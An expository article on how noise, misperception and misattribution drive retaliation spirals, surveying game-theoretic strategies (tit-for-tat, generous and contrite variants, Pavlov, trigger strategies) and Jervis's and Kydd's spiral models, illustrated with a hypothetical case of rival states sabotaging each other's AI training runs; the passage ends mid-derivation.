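# Retaliation spirals under noise and misattribution: formal models and evidence

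## What a retaliation spiral is and how errors enter

A retaliation spiral is a series of hostile acts, each a response to the one before, so that the exchange outlasts its original cause. Feuds, border clashes and exchanges of cyberattacks can all take this form. Game theorists and political scientists have studied these spirals since the early Cold War, largely because they can arise even when both sides prefer peace and the first attack was an accident or never happened.

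In a hypothetical case, State A has spent months training a large AI model when the run fails. The cause is a faulty batch of chips, but A's engineers do not discover this. A's intelligence service knows that a rival, State B, fears falling behind and has spied on A's laboratories before, so A concludes that B sabotaged the run. A responds with a covert attack on the cooling system of one of B's datacenters, meant to delay B by about as much time as A lost. B did not cause the failure, so its government sees the attack as unprovoked and hits back somewhat harder to discourage another. To A, this second attack looks like proof that B was hostile all along.

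The case is invented, but its first step is plausible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that the outcomes of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs. The paper uses this to explain why sabotage can be hard to detect, but it also means that the owner of a run that failed by itself cannot easily rule out sabotage.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

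Much of the formal work on retaliation starts from the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The game takes its name from the mathematician Albert Tucker's story of two arrested accomplices.

Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For rival states, cooperating could mean leaving the other's projects alone, and defecting could mean attacking them. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff, S. Two cooperators each get the reward, R, and two defectors each get the punishment, P. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The most common values are T = 5, R = 3, P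 = 1 and S = 0, which give the following table, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

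Players can retaliate only if the game is repeated, because punishment has to come in a round after the defection. The number of rounds must also be uncertain. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it. Nothing they do earlier can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Theorists therefore usually assume that the game continues after each round with a fixed probability, δ. This number is also called the discount factor, because it can represent a player's patience, meaning the weight they give to the next round's payoff relative to this one's.

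Suppose that B cooperates until A first defects, and then defects forever. If A always cooperates, its expected payoff is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). If A defects at once, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating does at least as well when δ is at least 1/2, or in general at least (T − R)/(T − P). When the future is long enough, the prospect of retaliation can therefore keep two self-interested rivals cooperating.

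The calculation assumes that B always sees A's move correctly. If B mistakes restraint for an attack even once, its rule leaves both players with a payoff of 1 per round for the rest of the game. Milder rules also have trouble with mistakes. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move.

If the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, cooperating becomes the better choice against a partner who cooperates, since 3 beats 2, while defecting is still better against a partner who defects, since 1 beats 0. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are then both stable, and both players prefer restraint. This is a coordination game known as the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. If A thinks that B will cooperate with probability q, cooperating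 yields 3q and defecting yields 2q + (1 − q), so A should cooperate only if q is at least one half.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would like to attack, and only the prospect of retaliation stops it. In the coordination game, a side attacks out of fear, and retaliation gives the other side more to fear. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) therefore bases its version of the spiral model on the coordination game. Its deterrence model is a hybrid in which one side would like to attack and the other wants to attack only in response to an attack. Governments seldom know for certain which of these situations they are in, because that depends on what the rival wants.

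### Kinds of error

Noise is any chance that an act is carried out or perceived differently from what was intended. Studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma often consider only errors in carrying out an act. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, treat noise as random errors in implementing a choice. Au and Nau, in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, define the noise level as the small probability of such an accident, for example when a player means to defect but cooperates.

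An implementation error occurs when a player does something other than what it meant to do, and knows it. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied such errors in the laboratory. In their main treatments, a computer reversed an average of one intended move in eight. It told players when it had reversed their own move, but showed them only their partner's actual move, not the intended one. In the hypothetical case, an implementation error would occur if the code that A planted in B's cooling system spread to a city's power grid against A's orders. A would know that it had not meant to cause a blackout, but B would see the blackout and not A's intention.

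A perception error occurs when a player acts as intended but the other side sees a different act. A meant its strike on the cooling system as measured repayment, but B took it for an unprovoked attack. Perception errors are harder for the acting state to correct than implementation errors. A state that has blundered knows it owes an explanation or perhaps some compensation, but a state whose act was misread may not suspect that anything needs explaining.

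When attacks are covert, the victim also has to work out whether it was attacked and by whom. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several potential attackers and observes only a noisy signal. One possible signal indicates "business as usual", and the others point more or less strongly to an attack by a particular suspect. Three mistakes are possible, and the recorded cases in the table are the paper's examples.

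| Error | Meaning | In the hypothetical case | Recorded case |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The defender perceives an attack when none took place | A takes a chip fault for sabotage | In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. Hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party had staged it. |
| Detection failure | An attack takes place and the defender does not notice | B really does sabotage the run, and A puts the failure down to bad chips | The Stuxnet worm disrupted centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant for over a year. The Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. |
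| Misidentification | The defender blames a real attack on the wrong party | A third state, C, sabotages the run, and A blames B | In 1998 US investigators first attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. |

Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. An Iranian official who suspected domestic sabotage had noticed an attack but blamed the wrong party, which is closer to misidentification than to detection failure. In the Michigan case, someone was probing the database, but that person was not an enemy. For a study of retaliation, the more important distinction is between errors that expose an innocent party to punishment and errors that let a guilty one escape. False alarms and misidentifications both expose innocent parties, and "misattribution" covers both kinds of error.

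A misperception can also be public, meaning both sides know what was perceived, or private, meaning only the perceiver does. In the hypothetical case, A kept its suspicion to itself, so its misperception was private. If A had announced that its run had failed and that it held B responsible, the misperception would have been public. B would then have understood the attack on its datacenter as retaliation, or might have prevented it by opening its records to inspection.

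Acemoglu and Wolitzky call B's situation a "misunderstanding" because B does not know what A perceived and so misreads the reason for A's reply. In their repeated game, two peaceable players eventually recover from public misperceptions, but a single private one can keep them in conflict permanently. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, on how this looks to people in a conflict: "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence." Covert retaliation makes the problem worse because a state that hides its attack usually also has to hide the grievance that prompted it.

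### Why a working threat will hit the innocent

A threat of retaliation deters only if the other side expects the defender to carry it out. When each side can see perfectly what the other does, the threat can work without the defender ever having to strike, because a would-be attacker who is certain of retaliation stays at peace.

With noise, the defender will sometimes perceive an attack that did not occur. If it retaliates, it punishes an innocent party. If it holds back in doubtful cases, a real attacker can hope its attack will be mistaken for an accident, and the threat of retaliation deters less.

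The more effectively a threat of retaliation deters attacks, the larger the share of retaliation that falls on innocent rivals. Let p be the probability that a rival attacks and π the probability that the defender perceives an attack when there was none, and assume, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky do, that the defender notices every real attack. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a perceived attack is real is p/(p + (1 − p)π). If π is 5 percent and the rival attacks half the time, a perceived attack is real in about 95 percent of cases. If the rival attacks only once in a hundred opportunities, the figure falls to about 17 percent. A fully deterred rival never attacks, so every perceived attack is a false alarm.

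Mistaken retaliation can also make the threat of retaliation a weaker deterrent. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, an attacker is deterred by the difference between its chance of facing retaliation if it attacks and its chance if it does not. Suppose those chances are 60 and 20 percent. Only the 40-point gap deters, because the attacker faces a 20 percent risk even if it does nothing. A defender who strikes after every suspicious failure raises both chances and may not widen the gap. Mistaken retaliation is a danger in practice too. During the 1998 intrusions, which appeared to come from Abu Dhabi, the United States went as far as sending a strike team there.

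The problem is pressing for AI because of a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and colleagues define MAIM as a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance with preventive sabotage, from covert interference with training runs to physical strikes on datacenters. They believe the AI superpowers are already in this position. Such a state would have to decide, whenever a large training run failed, whether a rival had caused the failure and whether to retaliate.

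### What different kinds of evidence can show

There is little direct evidence on states sabotaging each other's AI projects, so the case for or against threatening such sabotage has to rest on more general findings about retaliation. Formal models can show that a spiral follows from certain assumptions and which assumption is responsible, but not that real governments meet those assumptions.

Computer tournaments pit strategies against one another over many rounds, with or without noise. Wu and Axelrod combined tournaments with theoretical analysis and ecological simulation, in which more successful strategies become more common over time. Tournaments are good at exposing strategies that seem sensible but perform badly. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no strategy is best against all others, so a ranking always depends in part on which strategies entered.

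Experiments replace the programs with people, and the experimenter can vary the error rate and measure the effect. Fudenberg and colleagues recruited 384 volunteers at Harvard, who earned about $22 each, in a setting very different from a cabinet deciding on a military reply. The players also always saw the move their partner had actually made, so the results apply more to accidents than to private misperception, which may well be the greater danger between states.

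Event data record which state did what to which other state and when, and are compiled mostly from news reports. Researchers can use them to see whether governments answer hostility with hostility, and in what proportion. It is harder to tell whether one act caused the next or both had a common cause, and most covert acts are missing. War games and surveys put officials, students or, more recently, language models into an invented crisis. Researchers can then study choices that no government has yet faced, though the participants know that bad choices will have no real consequences.

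Case histories are the most direct evidence of how errors enter retaliation, since archives sometimes reveal what leaders believed when they struck back and whether they were right. But the sample is skewed, because historians are more likely to learn of a false alarm caught in time than of a covert reply to an attack that never happened, and because an uncorrected misattribution will appear in the record as justified retaliation.

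## Tit-for-tat and its forgiving variants when moves go wrong

Two players who both use tit-for-tat will cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the strategy famous with computer tournaments he ran around 1980, in which mistakes could not occur. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak point out in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (2007) that this hid a serious weakness. Tit-for-tat players cannot correct an error, so each keeps copying the other's last move.

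### One accident, then another

Suppose that A means to cooperate in round 2 but defects by accident. In the table, C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | D (accident) | C | D | C | D |
| **B** | C | C | D | C | D | C |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. In round 4 they swap roles, and they keep swapping until another error occurs. Every defection after round 2 is a reply to the one before, although neither player wanted to attack. With the standard payoffs, each player alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation.

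A second accident can end the feud or make it worse. In round 7, A is due to cooperate and B is due to defect. If B cooperates by accident, mutual cooperation resumes. If A defects by accident, both players keep defecting, each copying the other's last move.

| Round | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, if B slips** | D | C | C | C |
| **B, if B slips** | C | C (accident) | C | C |
| **A, if A slips** | D | D (accident) | D | D |
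| **B, if A slips** | C | D | D | D |

The players leave mutual defection only after a third error, in which one of them cooperates by mistake, and this returns them to alternating defection rather than mutual cooperation. Because A and B are equally likely to err, alternating defection is as likely to turn into mutual defection as into mutual cooperation. If errors are rare, the players end up spending half their time in alternating defection and a quarter each in mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Imhof and colleagues calculate their average payoff as (R + S + T + P)/4, which is 2.25 with the standard payoffs.

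In these traces both players move at once. States more often take turns, and then a single accident leads to unbroken defection. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) compares the simultaneous and alternating versions of the game. When players alternate and A defects by accident, B copies the defection, A copies B's, and neither ever has a cooperative move to copy. The exchange between A and B over the failed training run has this form. It would be even more destructive if each reply were larger than the last, but this is not possible under tit-for-tat, where each reply only matches the last move.

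### The long-run rate of cooperation

A short formula gives the damage for any error rate. Suppose that each of two identical players cooperates with probability p after the other has cooperated and with probability q after the other has defected. Let x be the share of rounds in which each player cooperates in the long run. A player's partner cooperated in the previous round with probability x and defected with probability 1 − x, so

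x = px + q(1 − x), and therefore x = q/(1 − p + q).

A tit-for-tat player who errs 5 percent of the time cooperates with probability 0.95 after its opponent cooperates and 0.05 after its opponent defects. When two such players meet, the long-run rate of cooperation is 0.05/0.10, or 50 percent. An error rate of 1 percent gives the same result (0.01/0.02), as does any small error rate ε, since ε/2ε = 1/2. With no errors, the formula gives 0/0 because the outcome depends entirely on the first moves.

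The formula agrees with Molander's main finding in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) that tit-for-tat's performance drops drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Fewer errors do slow the decline, however. The gap between the current rate of cooperation and the long-run rate is multiplied by p − q each round. Players who start out cooperating fall to 75 percent cooperation after about 7 rounds if they err 5 percent of the time, and after about 34 rounds if they err 1 percent of the time. Rivals who interact only a few times could therefore stop before cooperation gets close to its long-run rate.

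### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat players let a fixed share of defections, g, pass unpunished. This limits the length of a feud, since each reply has some chance of being the last. Molander showed that a player can afford some generosity of this kind without exposing itself to exploitation. The largest safe share, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund used in simulations in 1992, is

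g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each term rules out one way of exploiting a forgiving player. A rival that defects in every round earns T when the player forgives and P otherwise, for an average of gT + (1 − g)P. This is no more than the R it could get by cooperating as long as g is at most (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 with the standard payoffs.

A more careful rival could defect once and then go back to cooperating. It would gain T − R immediately but lose R − S in the next round if the player retaliated, which happens with probability 1 − g. The rival gains nothing on average from defecting as long as (1 − g)(R − S) is at least T − R, so g can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). With the standard payoffs this is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. Because this is the tighter limit, it sets the safe level of forgiveness.

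With errors of 5 percent, a player who means to forgive a third of defections cooperates after a defection with probability 0.35, because 95 percent of its intended forgiveness is carried out and 5 percent of its intended retaliation turns into cooperation by accident. The long-run rate of cooperation rises to 0.35/0.40, or 87.5 percent, and is about 97 percent when the error rate is 1 percent. An accidental defection still provokes retaliation, but the feud now lasts an average of two replies if no new errors occur.

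A small amount of forgiveness produces much of this gain. A player who forgives only one defection in ten cooperates about 74 percent of the time at an error rate of 5 percent, and about 92 percent at an error rate of 1 percent. Timmermans (2021) found the same pattern across several strategies in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, a student paper from Delft University of Technology. A state that doubts whether its rival is trustworthy could therefore forgive much less than a third of defections and still avoid most of the harm from feuding.

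Forgiving more than the safe share gives the rival a reason to defect. If g is 0.4, the rival gains 2 points from a single defection and then loses 1.8 on average, so it benefits from defecting occasionally, although constant defection still earns less than mutual cooperation. If g is 0.6, constant defection earns 3.4 points per round, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

The safe share also depends heavily on the temptation to attack, T. If T rises from 5 to 5.5, the limit falls from a third to a sixth, and at 6 it reaches zero. If T is only 2, as in the coordination game, both terms exceed 1 and a player could forgive every defection without tempting its rival. A government would therefore need to know how much its rival stands to gain from sabotage to judge how much forgiveness is safe. If it believes that an AI lead would bring lasting dominance, it will set T very high and conclude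 that almost no forgiveness is safe.

Players can also become more forgiving over time. When nobody attacks, players who never retaliate do as well as those who would, so they can become common enough for an attacker to exploit. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations in which players copy more successful strategies and sometimes try new ones. Cooperation typically broke down because players who had once retaliated drifted into being too lenient. In larger populations, a steady supply of new strategies slowed this drift and sustained cooperation for longer.

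Generous tit-for-tat also has a practical drawback, which is that the player must forgive at random. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) note in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that random factors are unpopular in public policy. A cabinet would be unlikely to decide at random whether to answer an attack on a datacenter. But if forgiveness followed a predictable rule, the rival would know which attacks would go unanswered.

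### Contrition and standing

Contrite tit-for-tat players decide when to forgive based on who is at fault rather than by chance. The economist Robert Sugden proposed the strategy in 1986. It tracks whether each player's "standing" is good or bad. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the rules. A player is in good standing if it cooperated in the last round, or if it defected while it was in good standing and the other player was not. Any other defection puts it in bad standing. A contrite player defects when it is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing, and otherwise cooperates.

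Suppose again that A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | A's move | B's move | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Both good |
| 2 | D (accident) | C | A bad, B good |
| 3 | C | D | Both good |
| 4 | C | C | Both good |

In round 3, B punishes A and keeps its good standing, because its defection was justified. A knows that it was at fault, so it cooperates. That restores A's standing, and the retaliation ends after B's single defection. The punishment also evens out the payoffs, so each player gets 5 points over rounds 2 and 3, one less than without the accident.

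Contrition doesn't make a player easy to exploit. A rival who attacks and then repents gets T in one round and S in the next, an average of 2.5 with the standard payoffs, and a rival who attacks without repenting faces defection every time. Boyd (1989) showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that once mistakes are possible, a modified tit-for-tat can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can spread in a population that uses it. Boerlijst and colleagues confirm this for contrite tit-for-tat, provided errors are rare and occur only in carrying out moves. Contrite tit-for-tat also outdid the generous version in Wu and Axelrod's tournament against players who had adapted to noise.

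Perception errors defeat it. In the next trace, both players cooperate in round 2, but A sees B defect.

| Round | A's move | B's move | Standing as A sees it | Standing as B sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Both good | Both good |
| 2 | C | C (A sees D) | A good, B bad | Both good |
| 3 | D | C | Both good | A bad, B good |
| 4 | C | D | A good, B bad | Both good |
| 5 | D | C | Both good | A bad, B good |

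A defects in round 3 to punish B. B doesn't know that A blames it for anything, so it sees an unprovoked attack and defects in round 4, expecting A to accept the punishment. But A thinks that B has already accepted its own punishment and that the matter is closed, so it sees B's defection as a second offence. The two players now alternate attacks, as tit-for-tat players do, until another error interrupts them. Each has followed the rules of contrition exactly and believes it has been in good standing all along.

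Misattributed sabotage produces this second kind of trace. An apology or an accepted punishment has to come from a party that knows what it did. When A mistook a chip fault for an attack, B had done nothing and so had no reason to offer either. The same would be true if a third state had sabotaged A's training run. Contrition could help in the case of the code that spread to a city's power grid, because A would know that it was at fault.

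If A announced its suspicion before retaliating, B could act as if the accusation were true, accept one punishment and return to cooperation in round 4. Contrite players would then recover from a public misperception as they do from an accident. However, an innocent state would have to accept an attack without retaliating. A dishonest rival could also invent an accusation whenever it wanted to attack without facing retaliation, so such a rule would need a way to check whether the original attack took place.

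Yi and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs neither randomness nor a record of players' standing, examining all 65,536 deterministic rules based on each player's last two moves. They required a rule to restore cooperation with a partner using the same rule, to exploit unconditional cooperators so that they could not spread, and never to enter a repeating pattern in which the rival came out ahead. Four rules met all three requirements, and they differed only in how they handled mistakes made by both players at once. No rule based on only the previous round met all three.

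One variant of tit-for-tat adds an exception for a player's own errors. A player who recognises that it has made an error switches to doing the opposite of the other side's last move. It returns to tit-for-tat once both have cooperated, or once the other side has defected twice in a row while the player cooperated. If A defects by accident against a partner with the same rule, both defect in the next round, then A alone cooperates, and then both cooperate. The rule does not require judging the other side's guilt, which is attractive between rivals who would never agree on that judgement. But A still has to know that it made the error, so the rule does not help a state that has mistaken a fault for an attack.

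### Win-stay, lose-shift and tit-for-two-tats

Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, ignores who was at fault and copes better with misperception. A player using it repeats their last move after getting T or R and switches after getting P or S, so they cooperate only if both players made the same move in the previous round.

When Pavlov player A accidentally defects against Pavlov player B, both defect in the next round, because A got a good result from defecting and B got a bad one from cooperating. Mutual defection then gives both a poor result, so they switch back to cooperation. Boerlijst and colleagues show that Pavlov players also recover when A wrongly sees B defect. A defects in response, both defect in the following round, and then both cooperate. B doesn't need to know why A defected, because both players return to cooperation after mutual defection whatever caused it.

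Pavlov is weak against a determined attacker. When it faces constant defection, it cooperates every second round, and the attacker gets T in those rounds. With the standard payoffs, the attacker averages 3, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* that Pavlov did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations, but Wu and Axelrod concluded that it was not robust.

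Boerlijst and colleagues also describe a "prudent" Pavlov, which returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It recovers from both implementation and perception errors. A constant attacker playing against it gets T only every third round and averages about 2.3 per round, so constant attack no longer matches the payoff from peace.

These recoveries depend on whether players move simultaneously or take turns. Two Pavlov players return to cooperation after both defect in the same round, which cannot happen when they take turns. Neill shows that an error between two alternating Pavlov players leads to a repeating six-turn cycle of temptation, punishment and sucker payoffs. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports payoffs for a turn-taking game with errors, in which two unconditional cooperators score 190 each, two Pavlov players about 107 and two tit-for-tat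 players about 105. Neill did find Pavlov-like strategies that recover when players alternate, but they need a longer memory. Covert attacks and their replies usually come in turns, so plain Pavlov's ability to recover from misperception is of limited use to states.

Tit-for-two-tats avoids the timing problem by retaliating only after two defections in a row, so a single accident or false alarm doesn't provoke a reply or start a feud. Many of the volunteers in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiments showed similar leniency. But a rival can tell exactly how much defection the strategy will tolerate, and Timmermans shows that the best way to exploit it is to defect every other round. Without errors, the rival then alternates between earning 5 and 3, averaging 4, while the tit-for-two-tats player averages 1.5.

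A rival can exploit tit-for-two-tats without planning to. Yi and colleagues found that a Pavlov player can fall into a four-round cycle with a tit-for-two-tats player, in which Pavlov defects three times and cooperates once. With the standard payoffs, Pavlov averages 2.75 per round and its partner 1.5. Timmermans compared generous tit-for-tat, which forgives at random, with a range of strategies between tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats. For each of those strategies, some version of generous tit-for-tat achieved more cooperation and was harder to exploit.

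### Punishment when nobody has cheated

All these strategies are meant to prevent mistaken punishment or cut it short. In some situations, however, players can cooperate only if they are willing to punish when nobody has done anything wrong. Green and Porter (1984) made this point with a model of a cartel in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*.

The firms in the cartel restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm secretly overproduces, but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed period and then restrict output again.

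In the equilibrium of Green and Porter's cartel model, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price reflects weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because if they let low prices pass, each firm could profit by overproducing and blaming weak demand, and the cartel would collapse. In one example, the firms check the price weekly, and a normal week has a 2.5 percent chance of setting off a ten-week price war. The firms then fight about one price war a year, which takes up a fifth of their time, although none of them has cheated. Porter's estimates for the American rail freight industry of the 1880s were close to these figures. That is some evidence that real rivals can behave this way, though Green and Porter call the model's direct applicability severely limited.

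The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that both players cooperate until an alarm goes off that both can see, then defect for k rounds, then cooperate again. The alarm goes off with probability π in a round in which both cooperate, and with a higher probability ρ if one of them defects. Peace lasts for 1/π rounds on average and pays 3 per round, and punishment lasts for k rounds and pays 1. For very patient players, one spell of punishment costs 2k/(1 + πk) compared with their average payoff over the whole cycle. A defection gains 2 points and adds ρ − π to the chance of punishment, so players refrain from defecting only if

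(ρ − π) × 2k/(1 + πk) ≥ 2, or k(ρ − 2π) ≥ 1.

If the alarm goes off in 60 percent of rounds with an attack and 5 percent of rounds without one, two rounds of punishment are enough to deter attacks, and the players spend about 9 percent of their time fighting. If the false alarm rate rises to 20 percent, punishment has to last at least five rounds. A false alarm then comes after five peaceful rounds on average, so even with five-round punishments, two players who attack only as agreed punishment spend half their time in conflict. If the alarm is less than twice as likely to go off in a round with an attack as in one without, no length of punishment will deter these players. Better detection reduces the harm to players who did not attack because it makes false alarms rarer and allows shorter punishments.

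Punishment of this kind is wasteful, but it doesn't provoke further retaliation, because it ends on a date everyone knows and nobody counts it as a new offence. Both features depend on a common signal. Green and Porter assume that all the firms see the same price, so they enter and leave a price war together. If only A sees the signal, B will take A's punishment for an attack and begin its own just as A's is ending, and the two can keep retaliating against each other. Rivals who suspect covert sabotage face this problem unless they share evidence about what went wrong.

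The table compares how the strategies handle accidents and false accusations. It leaves out detection failures, since an attack that nobody notices draws no reply. The middle column covers false alarms and misidentifications. The players move at the same time except where the table mentions turns.

| Strategy | After an accidental defection | After a private false accusation | Opening for a hostile rival |
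|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating attacks until another error | Alternating attacks until another error | No lasting gain from attacking |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Peace after two replies on average, if g is 1/3 | Peace, since forgiveness doesn't depend on guilt | Occasional or constant attack, if g exceeds the safe limit |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Peace after one accepted punishment | Alternating attacks, with each side sure that it is in the right | No lasting gain from attacking |
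| Pavlov | Peace after one round of mutual defection, but a lasting cycle if players take turns | Peace after one round of mutual defection, but a lasting cycle if players take turns | Constant attack, which succeeds every second round |
| Tit-for-two-tats | No retaliation | No retaliation after a single false alarm | Attack in every other round |
| Trigger strategy | Punishment for a fixed period, if both see the alarm | Punishments that fall out of step and set each other off | None, if alarms are accurate enough and punishment lasts long enough |

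## Distrust, misperception and the spiral model

Tit-for-tat and its variants respond only to moves. A government that sees an attack also draws conclusions about what its rival wants, and those conclusions can outlast the incident. In the hypothetical case, A's distrust of B helped start the exchange, and B's reply deepened that distrust.

### Jervis's two models

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Robert Jervis described two opposite ways such beliefs can lead to war. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, links each to a world war. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state goes too far because it underestimates how willing others are to fight, as in the usual account of World War II. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility and fight over differences they could have settled, as in one common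 account of World War I. Jervis doubts that either war fits its model closely.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| **What the adversary wants** | Security, and it would accept the status quo | Expansion, unless it expects others to stop it |
| **The mistake that leads to war** | Taking a frightened state for an aggressor | Taking an aggressor for a state with limited grievances |
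| **Effect of threats and punishment** | The adversary feels less safe and arms or hits back | The adversary holds back |
| **Effect of concessions** | The adversary has less to fear and may settle | The adversary sees weakness and demands more |

Firmness has opposite effects on aggressors and on states that want security because they are unsure about different things. An aggressor wonders only whether anyone will resist, so a credible threat can stop it. A state that wants security wonders whether others mean to attack it, and a threat suggests that they do.

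How the adversary sees itself also matters, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching memo on Jervis's book. Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it is only testing whether others have noticed. But some aggressors forget each act of aggression as soon as it is over. They see a firm response as unprovoked, so conciliation may be safer even though they are aggressive.

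Peaceful states can also frighten each other by protecting themselves. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many steps a state takes for its own security make other states less secure. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade.

This security dilemma is worse when leaders don't recognise it. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that no country had reason to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning an attack. On that reasoning, a country that objects to the treaty must be an aggressor. Jervis also describes the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to see Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about the causes of World War I.

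A long exchange of hostile acts doesn't show which model applies. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera notes that people commonly call any conflict that feeds on itself a "spiral", and that such conflicts can have several causes. Jervis argues that the spiral model does not explain the war between the United States and Japan, although the two countries answered each other's moves throughout the 1930s and up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, which the United States would fight rather than accept, so better information about each other's aims would not have removed the conflict.

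Jervis therefore thinks supporters of the two models disagree mainly about the adversary's intentions. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) gives a more recent example. After Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, Israel responded with a limited strike near Isfahan. Many of Israel's allies were relieved because they feared a larger strike would widen the war. A hard-line Israeli minister, however, called the strike "weak". Each view makes sense if its assumption about Iran is correct.

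Since intentions are hard to establish, Jervis recommends policies that won't fail disastrously if a state has misjudged its adversary. Such a policy would combine threats with reassurance. He concedes that neither governments nor academics have fully worked out how to do this.

### Kydd's formal version

The political scientist Andrew Kydd turned the spiral model into a game in work published in 1997 and 2005. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use a simplified version in which each state is either normal or bad. A bad state always attacks, and a normal state has the preferences of a player in the stag hunt. The table gives the stag hunt's payoffs.

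| | Other side holds back | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 1 | −l |
| **Attacks** | g | 0 |

Here g is the gain from striking first and l is the loss from being struck first, both measured against a payoff of 0 for open conflict. Peace is the best outcome for a normal state, so g is less than 1, and l is greater than 0. Each side's mistrust, μ, is the probability it assigns to the possibility that the other side is bad, and μ₀ is its value before play begins.

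Suppose that both states move at once and that a normal state expects other normal states to hold back. Holding back then yields (1 − μ) − μl on average, and attacking yields (1 − μ)g. Peace is possible only if holding back does at least as well for both sides, which requires

μ ≤ (1 − g)/(1 − g + l).

On this scale, g and l are both 0.5 in the earlier stag hunt example, so the threshold is still one half. If l rises to 2, the threshold falls to 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. A normal state would then attack even if it thought there was a 75 percent chance that the other was normal too.

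Both sides have to trust each other enough for peace to hold. If everyone knows that A is normal but A strongly mistrusts B, A will attack to protect itself. A normal B can foresee this, so it attacks too, even though it knows A is normal.

The states in Kydd's model also receive some information about each other's type before they choose, and it is sometimes wrong. A normal state that receives a false warning may attack another normal state, and Kydd calls the resulting conflict tragic. This can happen even if neither side is biased or irrational. But if the information is reasonably good, a state that looks aggressive usually is. Kydd concluded that tragic spirals should make up only a small share of observed conflicts, and that this share should shrink as information improves.

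### One side moves first

Acemoglu and Wolitzky test this conclusion in a game in which A moves first and B responds to what it sees. As in the earlier false-alarm calculation, B notices every real attack but also sees one with probability π when A holds back. A normal B that sees restraint can be sure that A is normal, because bad states never hold back. If B sees an attack, its mistrust rises to

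μ₀/(μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)π).

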